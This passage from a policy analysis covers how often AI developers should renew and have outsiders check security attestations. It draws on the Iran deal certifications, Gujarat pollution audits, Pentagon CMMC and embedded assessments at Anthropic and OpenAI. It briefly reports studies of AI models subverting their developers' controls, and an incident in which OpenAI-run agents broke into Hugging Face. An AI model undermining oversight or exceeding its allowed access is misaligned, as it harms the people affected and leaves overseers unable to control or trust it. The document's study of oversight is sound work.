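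1. Iran was "transparently, verifiably, and fully implementing" the agreement
2. Iran had committed no material breach, or had cured any that it had committed
3. Iran had taken no action, covert or open, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme
4. suspending the sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done, and vital to American national security.

The first three concern Iran's conduct, and international inspectors had evidence on much of it. The fourth is a judgement about American policy, and a president could change his mind about it even if Iran's conduct stayed the same.

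A missing certification gave party leaders in Congress 60 days to introduce a bill, with wording fixed in advance, to restore sanctions. Sanctions did not return automatically. Members couldn't amend the bill, and the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, but the president could still veto it. The sanctions relief depended on separate waivers. The president had to renew one every 120 days and the others about every six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*.

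Lake (2017), in *Trump Just Came Very Close to Killing the Iran Deal*, recalls that the certification was routine under President Obama. President Trump had campaigned against the deal, but his Secretary of State, Rex Tillerson, certified in a single sentence that all the conditions "are met as of April 18, 2017" (Tillerson, 2017, *House Document 115-32*). In the same letter, Tillerson announced a review of whether suspending the sanctions was vital to national security, which was one of the conditions he had just certified.

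In July Trump agreed to sign the certification again, but only after hours of arguing with his security advisers, according to The Hindu's *Reluctant Trump recertifies Iran deal* (2017). He had accepted the April renewal on condition that his team produce a new strategy for confronting Iran, and he set further conditions in July, according to a press account in Ploughshares' *Iran Deal is Recertified, but Still in Danger*. The day after the July renewal, the administration announced new sanctions on Iranian individuals and organisations. A week later Trump said he would be surprised if Iran was in compliance at the next deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, July 27, 2017*.

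On 13 October 2017, Trump refused to certify. In his speech, transcribed in The Iran Primer's *Trump Speech on Iran*, he accused Iran of "multiple violations" but based his refusal on the fourth condition. The same day, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, reported that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments and that inspectors had reached every location they needed to visit (*Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*).

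The most concrete violation cited in the speech was that Iran had twice held more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use. Both cases dated from 2016, and Iran had shipped the excess abroad each time, so the administration had certified Iran twice since then. Two days after the speech, Tillerson said in an interview reprinted by The Iran Primer that Iran had remedied its violations and was back in "technical compliance".

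Trump thus refused on the judgement that the deal was a bad bargain, because Iran had received its money first and key limits on its programme would later expire. The fourth condition allowed a president to refuse for that reason, and refusing was arguably more honest than signing had been in April. But the agreement had contained those features since 2015, and the main change outsiders could see between July and October 2017 was in Trump's willingness to sign.

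Congress let its 60 days run out. On 12 January 2018 Trump renewed the sanctions waivers, and a day later he again refused to certify that the relief was appropriate. He also demanded that Congress and the European allies fix the agreement. In March a senior State Department official said that Iran was complying. On 8 May, four days before a key waiver was due to expire, Trump announced that the United States would reimpose all the sanctions. Amano was still reporting Iran's compliance four months after the American exit, according to Azernews' *Iran living up to its commitments under nuclear deal, Amano says*.

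The certification didn't legally cause the exit, since Trump could have left the agreement at any time and did not use the 2015 Act to do so. It may have delayed the exit by giving him something smaller to do first. He told reporters in October that he liked "a two-step process much better". Still, the 90-day interval meant that he faced the question five times in a year, and officials who wanted to keep the deal had to win the argument every time. The yearly certification for Pakistan had the opposite problem, because presidents kept signing it while the facts got worse.

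### Fixed dates and event triggers

Under the same Act, a suspected breach could also start the process. The president had to pass credible information about a potentially significant breach to Congress within 10 days of receiving it. Within another 30 days, he had to determine whether the breach was material and whether Iran had cured it. An uncured material breach let Congress hold the same fast vote as a missing certification did.

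Trump alleged violations by Iran but did not make a formal finding of them. That would have been harder than using the fixed-date rule, which required only a judgement from him. The Congressional Research Service thought that a finding could apparently rest only on Iran's nuclear commitments, and that other governments would almost certainly have asked whether the inspectors agreed.

Event triggers have a serious weakness when an interested party has to report the event, because outsiders can't tell a developer that is keeping quiet about an intruder from one that has had no intruder. With a fixed date, everyone can see when it passes without a signature. Fixed dates are also better at catching slow decline, such as a growing number of former employees whose passwords still work.

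For the model-weights statement, a drafter could combine quarterly dates with these triggers:

| Trigger | Wording that someone could check | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer finishes training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not it releases the model | Calling the model an update of an old one |
| Material change, meaning one that makes the old statement misleading | A complete copy of the weights goes to a company or building that was not on the last register | Splitting the copy into incomplete parts |
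| Incident | The developer finds any sign of unauthorised access | Not investigating alarms |
| Change of ownership | A person or company gains the power to appoint most of the board | Gaining influence through loans or supply contracts |

A change of ownership belongs on the list because new owners can cut the security budget or replace the head of security. The old statement might still be accurate on the day of the sale, but the people who vouched for it might soon be gone.

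### How many models fit into one year

A rule that required a new statement for every model launch would generate a lot of paperwork. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list 11 launches of general-access models between 5 February and 7 October 2026, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. An annual statement signed on the last day of 2025 would have been followed by launches on 12 dates by early December 2026, an average of 25 days apart. Quarterly statements would have kept up only partly, since the second and third quarters each had four launch dates.

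OpenAI has moved nearly as fast. It released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by late April. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) dates the next version to 26 June, and GPT-6 Astra followed just over a year after the first GPT-5 models, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. OpenAI would have released five newer versions before an annual statement signed for GPT-5.2 expired.

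Many of these launches were of models no more capable than what the company already had. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, "does not advance our capability frontier", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic launched models on seven dates after Fable 5, and only Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 replaced its strongest public model. A renewal requirement triggered only by a new strongest public model would have applied twice instead of seven times.

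That limit would suit a statement about dangerous capabilities better than one about behaviour. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk, the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In an automated test of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. An old statement about behaviour can therefore become untrue even when the new model is less capable.

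These jumps also make a constant failure rate unrealistic. If each launch has a chance k of making the statement false, the chance that it is still true after m launches is (1 − k)ᵐ. With k at 2.5% and 12 launches, that is 74%, the same as in the constant-rate example. But the risk now falls on 12 known dates, so a short statement after each launch would cover it better than a longer one each quarter.

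A statement renewed only at launch would also miss some changes. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic noted in the changelog of the model's *System Card* (2026) that the earlier text had described the initial version of some safeguards. Mythos also existed before any customer could use it. A leak revealed its name in March, 12 days before Anthropic announced the model, and thieves would have wanted the weights as soon as training ended. For weight security, the end of training is a better trigger for renewal than the launch.

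### What frequent renewal costs

One round of the attempted thefts in the checkable statement takes up to 58 days, with four weeks for testing and 30 days for repairs. Quarterly rounds would be possible, but testers would spend 16 weeks a year at every developer. A full round after each of 12 launches would take up to 696 days.

Frequent signing can also become routine, and a signer who has sent the same letter ten times is likely to copy it an eleventh time. Routine signatures under Obama weren't necessarily careless, since inspectors' reports supported them. Requiring signers to list what has changed since the last signature makes copying harder, because an inspector can compare the list with the records.

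The drawback drafters seem most likely to overlook is that each renewal gives leverage to whoever can refuse it. In the dispute over the Iran nuclear deal, Trump used that leverage on his own advisers in 2017 and on European governments in 2018, whose diplomats spent months looking for a side agreement that would satisfy him. In a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, quarterly renewals would give a Secretary of Commerce the same leverage four times a year.

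If the Secretary had a 5% chance of refusing each renewal because of an unrelated quarrel, a developer with secure weights would get through the year without a refusal 95% of the time with annual renewals, 81% with quarterly ones and 54% with monthly ones. Quarrels carry over from one renewal to the next, so the real gap would probably be smaller. More frequent renewals would provide fresher information, but they would still add a large risk of refusal for unrelated reasons.

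A government also doesn't need a short interval to deal with emergencies, because it can act between renewals. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July, and no renewal was due on either date.

When a developer signs a statement about itself, nobody else can withhold the signature as leverage, and the bigger danger is that signing becomes routine. Frequent renewal therefore suits a developer's factual statements better than a politician's judgements.

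### Choosing the interval and the triggers

1. Separate the clauses by how quickly they can become false. The register of copies could be wrong within a week, while the results of a thorough security test should last longer.
2. Estimate r for each clause by dividing known failures by years of observation. Three failures among five developers over two years give 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3 a year. If there were no failures in N developer-years, r could still be as high as 3 ÷ N, because a clean record would then have a chance of e^(−3), or about 5%. Undiscovered failures make both estimates too low.
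3. Decide the lowest chance q of the statement still being true that a reader can accept on the last day, and calculate T = −ln(q) ÷ r. For a q of 90%, the interval is about a year if r is 0.1, four months if r is 0.3, and 38 days if r is 1.
4. Compare T with the time that a real check takes. If the check takes longer, do it less often and rely on triggers in between.
5. Define each trigger by a record that an inspector can get, never by a product's name or version number, which the developer chooses. Require a short statement within a fixed number of days, confirming that the last full one is still true or naming what has changed.
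6. Keep policy judgements out of the frequent renewals, and require anyone who refuses to name the clause that is false.
7. After two years, count the problems that renewals caught and triggers missed. If there were none, consider a longer interval, but first have inspectors test a few of the clean statements.

With r at 0.3 and q at 90%, the model-weights rule could look like this:

| Part of the statement | Signer | Regular renewal | Between renewals |
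|---|---|---|---|
| Register of copies, approvals, incident reports and the signer's knowledge of other problems | The developer's officers | Every three months | Short statement within 10 days of any trigger |
| Results of the attempted thefts | The developer's officers | Every year | New test after an incident or a move to a new site |
| The contracts serve the national interest | The Secretary of Commerce | Every year | None |

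## Checking the statement

In the earlier Bayes calculation, an outside check cut the chance that an insecure developer signs from 70% to 10%. That figure was invented, and real checks range from very effective to almost useless. Their effectiveness depends mostly on what the checker can see and whose goodwill the checker needs to keep getting work.

### From no check to government inspection

The table applies seven kinds of check to the checkable version of the model-weights statement, which includes a register of copies, an approval log, attempted thefts and incident reports.

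| Check | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | A theft that becomes public, or a false clause that an employee exposes | Almost everything else |
| Documents on request | Records that contradict the statement, such as a copy with one approval | A server that appears in no record, and any record the developer doesn't hand over |
| Internal audit | Careless mistakes and forgotten copies, because the developer's own staff can look anywhere | Whatever executives would rather leave alone |
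| Outside auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | Bad habits that insiders no longer notice | Problems that would cost the auditor next year's contract |
| Auditor whom someone else assigns and pays from a common fund | The same problems, with much less reason to leave them out | Changes between visits |
| Resident examiners, who work inside the company all year | Slow decline, and rules that staff routinely ignore | Anything outside the systems they can open, and faults they have come to accept as normal |
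| Government inspection | Evidence that the developer refuses to share, if inspectors can compel it | Problems that need scarce expertise, or that the government would prefer not to find |

The order is rough, because an internal auditor usually knows more than an outside one, and an inspector who visits for two days may see less than either. Drafters can also combine checks, for example by having inspectors repeat a sample of an auditor's work.

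METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done a good deal of document review. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic gave METR five passages cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The public report included none of this material. Document reviewers can still only question what somebody has written down.

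METR went further in a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside these companies act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

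Developers have also long invited outsiders to test models before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of deception, autonomy and hacking ability, among other things. It says the work is open-ended and the outside teams use their own methods, but OpenAI chose the teams. A large field experiment in India tested how reports change when the party being assessed chooses the assessor.

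### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many of its more polluting plants to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditor measures the plant's emissions and reports them to the state pollution regulator. Until the experiment, each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid the auditor directly, so an auditor with a reputation for finding violations could expect to lose clients.

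Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they changed this for two years. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The plant could not choose its auditor, because the scheme assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
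- Engineers from independent technical colleges revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat measurements.

The remaining plants carried on as before. The researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups to compare what auditors reported with what came out of the chimneys and pipes.

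Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests they wrote down numbers that would pass.

These real figures can go into the Bayes calculation. Of 100 plants under the old rules, 59 broke the limit and auditors passed 93. If the seven plants that failed had all broken the limit, 52 of the 93 clean reports were false. A clean report would then raise the probability that a plant complied from 41% to only 44%.

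Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the standard. If the same reduction applied to particulates, about 10 of 51 clean reports would be false, and a clean report would raise the reader's confidence from 41% to about 80%. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work in the two groups. Evidently the firms knew how to measure pollution, and many had chosen not to report it.

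The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ from each other), averaged across air and water pollutants. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest reports probably would have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements, or the reverse. It also relied on a regulator that was willing to try the changes. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015, which is some evidence that it works outside a research project.

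### How far this carries over to AI

Two competent people checking some clauses of the model-weights statement should reach the same answer, just as two engineers measuring the same chimney's smoke on the same day should get similar numbers. For example, a second approval is either in the log or missing from it. The log is even easier to re-check than the smoke, which disperses, because the log remains unless somebody alters it.

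The attempted thefts are harder to re-check. A second team might find a route that the first team missed, even if the first team was competent and honest. Statements about how a model behaves are harder still. This winter Apollo Research, another AI testing group, will assess claims at OpenAI, including one that the company's models have not tried to subvert its controls during internal use. A single example would disprove that claim, but a second search that also finds nothing doesn't show that the first assessor looked properly. Paying assessors for accuracy, as the Gujarat scheme did, requires a right answer to compare their findings with, and often nobody has one. In some cases a regulator could get around this by planting known faults, such as a dummy weights file on an unregistered server, and counting how many each assessor finds.

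The small number of developers also makes re-checks less effective. Suppose the government repeats a random fifth of all assessments, and a repeat always exposes a fake. An assessor that fakes ten reports has an 89% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but one that fakes a single report has only a 20% chance, which is below the 25% detection threshold in the earlier example. With only a handful of developers, the government would have to repeat nearly every assessment.

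Random assignment needs a pool of assessors who can each take any developer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), concludes that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. Government examiners would therefore do all the work at first. Later, each developer would be assessed by both the government and an accredited verifier the developer chooses, and eventually by two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. That final stage applies half of the Gujarat reform. The regulator could also use a large gap between the two reports to decide where to look.

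Developers also have a reason to resist rotation that the plants in Gujarat mostly lacked. An assessor who moves between competing AI companies could carry trade secrets from one to another. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express, 2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring assessors from working inside two companies at the same time. Some such rule seems reasonable, but an assessor who can serve only one developer at a time depends more on that developer.

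Time is another limit. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. As AI agents improve, they will probably let a small team review much more material, but the team will then have to check the agents as well as the company.

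### How the Pentagon stopped relying on contractors' own scores

The US Defense Department has spent years moving from self-attestation to outside checks in an area very close to the security of model weights. From the end of 2017, its contractors had to protect sensitive but unclassified information by meeting 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company promised to do so by signing the contract, and in most cases nobody checked whether it did.

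In a 2019 audit of nine contractors, the department's inspector general found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some had basic failings, such as weak passwords and logins that needed only one form of proof.

In late 2020 the department began requiring contractors to score themselves and post the result in a government database. A perfect score was 110, and contractors lost one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, so the lowest possible score was −203. The rule set no passing score. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors commissioned by the security firm CyberSheath, 87% reported scores below 70. CyberSheath sells help with compliance, so it stood to benefit from low scores, but the contractors reported the scores themselves.

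Other contractors posted high scores they had not earned. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score for another eleven months, after the government had subpoenaed the company. It later paid to settle a fraud claim.

These cases are too few, and too far from random, to give an industry-wide error rate. They do show that the government could miss a 246-point gap for over a year, because the database recorded a number without any evidence for it.

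The replacement is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department launched it in 2020 with five levels, then cut them to three in 2021 after smaller contractors complained about the expense.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary non-public information about the contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
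| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified defence information | 110 | For most contracts an accredited private firm, for some the contractor, every three years |
| 3 | The same, for the most critical programmes | The 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, a senior official of the company has to affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. The affirmation covers the gap between assessments. If companies lapsed at the rate of 0.3 a year used in the earlier example, only 41% of those that passed an assessment would still comply three years later. The yearly signature gives each company a reason to check its compliance before then. The signer still has an interest in the result, though a false affirmation can lead to a fraud case.

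At Level 2, a company that falls short can still win contracts if it scores at least 88 out of 110 and has met the requirements that the rule treats as essential. It then has 180 days to meet the rest, and its status lapses if it doesn't.

The department is phasing in the programme over three years. From 10 November 2025 it could require the self-assessed levels in new contracts. Under the rule, outside assessments at Level 2 become a general condition on 10 November 2026, with Level 3 following a year later and full coverage in November 2028. The main change in the first phase was that a named official now affirmed the self-assessments.

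Contractors object mainly to the cost. The department estimated that one three-year cycle of outside assessment and affirmations would cost a small company about $105,000. It left out the cost of meeting the requirements because, it argued, contractors had been obliged to meet them since 2017. That argument is legally sound but probably doesn't persuade a company with 20 employees that has only now learned how far behind it is. Some such companies may stop bidding for defence work.

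There are also few assessors. The department expected around 77,000 companies to need an outside assessment, or more than 25,000 a year once the programme is fully running. When the first phase began, fewer than 100 firms were authorised to do them. Each would have to finish about 255 a year, roughly one every working day. The phased rollout gives the market time to grow, and assessors could be less afraid of losing clients while companies are competing for them.

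The contractor chooses and pays its assessor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules. CMMC adds protections that those audits lacked. An accreditation body oversees the assessors, an assessor can't assess a company it recently helped to prepare, and the government can send its own team, whose result overrides the assessor's. Whether these are enough depends a lot on how often the government sends a team. If it rarely does, then judging by Gujarat's record, many assessors will probably find scores just over 88.

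### METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. Researchers call this an embedded assessment.

Anthropic announced the first on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's post at length, reports that employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company fears that architecture details could leak because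 evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it aims to share them when an important question depends on them. The six are also walled off from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

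Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic can block publication of a review on one of the gravest subjects. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

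Bargaining seems to have improved the terms. Sources told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions.

The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. It fits METR's access better than its power. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can only publish its findings. Publication may still be a strong sanction for a company that depends on its reputation for safety, but it works only if customers or legislators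 react.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to the scale of the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because keeping up with the internal documents would take most of their time. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Krell is surely right that six people can't check everything, but a checkable statement doesn't require them to. Six people could check every entry in a register of weight copies, but even a much larger team couldn't verify the statement "Anthropic's models are safe."

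### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its first assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the general terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company's September principles included time to fix the problems assessors found before publication. A short delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. A delay is much less justified for a finding that the company broke its own rules.

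The assessors' tasks differ a lot.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control.
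- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce, a nonprofit, published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). It says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Disputes can go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

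OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, a far wider category than Anthropic's narrow ones. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the committee will receive the complete report. Under the same limit, published results on the model-weights statement would leave out the models that thieves most want.

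Apollo negotiated a different protection, the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential to the pilot. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

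Apollo may talk only to staff OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

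This puts a small attestation inside an assessment, and in some ways it is a good design. An employee's private remark becomes a statement that the company stands behind, and readers can see a refusal and treat it as bad news, as Grossman's apple buyers would. But OpenAI also learns what its employees have been telling the assessors, and Richard Barlow's career at the Defense Department shows why that might keep people quiet.

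Critics think the programme falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the most important gap for anyone relying on an attestation, because developers would most often attest that they comply with their stated rules. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers think the limits on Apollo's access could leave it without a definite finding.

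Three former OpenAI safety researchers also object. OpenAI dismissed them in October in a dispute over sharing sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised access. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones, which made similar criticisms, is suing OpenAI. But Transluce and OpenAI confirm most of the facts these critics rely on, so the dispute is about how much the limits matter.

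OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Its spokesperson says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. That is a fair defence of a pilot on a narrow question, but a weaker one against the charge that the company chose the questions.

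A pilot is also limited by its length. Six weeks of access can support one signed statement, but a statement renewed every three months needs a checker who still has access at each renewal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for raising urgent problems.

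### Is the checker independent?

A reader can find most of the problems in these cases by asking who selects the checker, who pays, who sees the full report, and who can end the engagement.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the full report | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator | The plant, by hiring someone else next year |
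| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central fund | The plant and the regulator | Not the plant |
| CMMC Level 2, outside assessment | The contractor, from an accredited list | The contractor | The contractor and the Defense Department | The contractor, by choosing another firm |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially independent of it | METR's team and Anthropic | Probably either side, since no law requires it |
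| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, apart from computing and workspace | Transluce, OpenAI and its foundation's safety committee | It expires after six weeks |

The payment column can be the least informative, though it gets the most attention. METR and Transluce do better on payment than the assessors in the Pentagon's programme, but the developer still picks them and could decline to invite them back. An assessor that takes no money may still want the access for its research and its standing.

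The column on who sees the report matters more than it appears to. Under CMMC, the government gets the result even if the contractor dislikes it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, no government body is guaranteed the unredacted findings, so the people who could act on a bad report may never see its worst findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen, for example, if the public can cite a report but not examine it.

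For the model-weights rule, Congress could have the Department of Commerce vet a list of assessors and pick one at random for each developer, excluding anyone who has recently worked for that developer or hopes to. Developers would pay a fee, set in advance, into a common fund. The full report would go to the developer, the Secretary and the department's inspector general on the same day, so that a Secretary who is eager to sign can't withhold it. Anyone who ended an assessment early would have to give the inspector general written reasons. Because there would be few reports, a second team would repeat the factual checks at every developer each year, and the law would bar any assessor whose report that team found false.

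## What AI companies sign to sell to the US government

An AI company that sells to a US agency promises in its contract how its model will behave, where data may go and what the company will report. It rarely signs a separate certificate about the model. Each time it sends an invoice, it implies that it has kept its promises. Whether the government can punish a broken promise depends mostly on fraud law, which is much better suited to some promises than others.

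The table covers three rules written for AI and two broader certifications that have run into trouble.

| Obligation | Who signs | What the signature vouches for | Renewal | If it fails | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department neutrality clause | The contractor, and subcontractors at every level | The model is accurate and favours no party or ideology | Yearly re-check | Time to fix it, then withheld payment or termination | In force since May 2026 |
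| General Services Administration clause 552.239-7001 | The main contractor | Reasonable efforts at accuracy, and limits on the use of government data | None, but notices after certain events | Suspension or termination | In force since October 2026, pending formal rulemaking |
| National security memorandum NSPM-11 | No company; an agency head reports each exception | The exception is necessary for national security | One year at most | The contract ends | In force since June 2026 |
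| Anti-diversity certification | Contractors and grant recipients | They run no diversity programmes that break discrimination law | Each new award | Liability for fraud | In use, with lawsuits continuing |
| Secure software form | The software company's chief executive or a delegate | The company follows listed security practices | Major new versions | The agency stops using the software | Optional since January 2026 |

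### A promise that the model is neutral

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not slant its answers to favour a dogma, and that developers not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

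In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Agencies had to include the principles in every new purchase of a language model and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal journal, notes that agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to set up a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles.

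The vendor must provide an acceptable use policy, a "card" summarising the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a contact for complaints. An agency can ask for more, such as bias test results or details of any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought advised against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. His rules exempt national security systems and expire on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

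Vendors supply nearly all of this evidence. Hickok (2026) objects that the rules subject existing contracts to only weak scrutiny and let vendors evaluate themselves.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a Department of Energy letter to its purchasing staff, contains the contract clause closest to a recurring attestation. A contractor must re-verify at least once a year that its system still complies. It must also keep records of its tests, including "prompt pairs", which ask the model matching questions from opposite political sides and compare the answers. But it sends the department a summary only on request, so it could go for years without signing anything new.

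Under the same clause, the contractor agrees that compliance is "material" to payment, an important term in fraud law. If the department finds a serious failure, it sends a written notice and sets a deadline for the contractor to fix the problem at its own expense. Only after that can it withhold payment, switch off functions, record the failure against the company's reputation as a supplier or move to terminate the contract. For now the letter does not cover management and operating contracts, the kind under which outside organisations run the national laboratories.

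### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government buy from, so its terms apply much more widely than the Energy Department's. It went through three versions of one AI clause in seven months.

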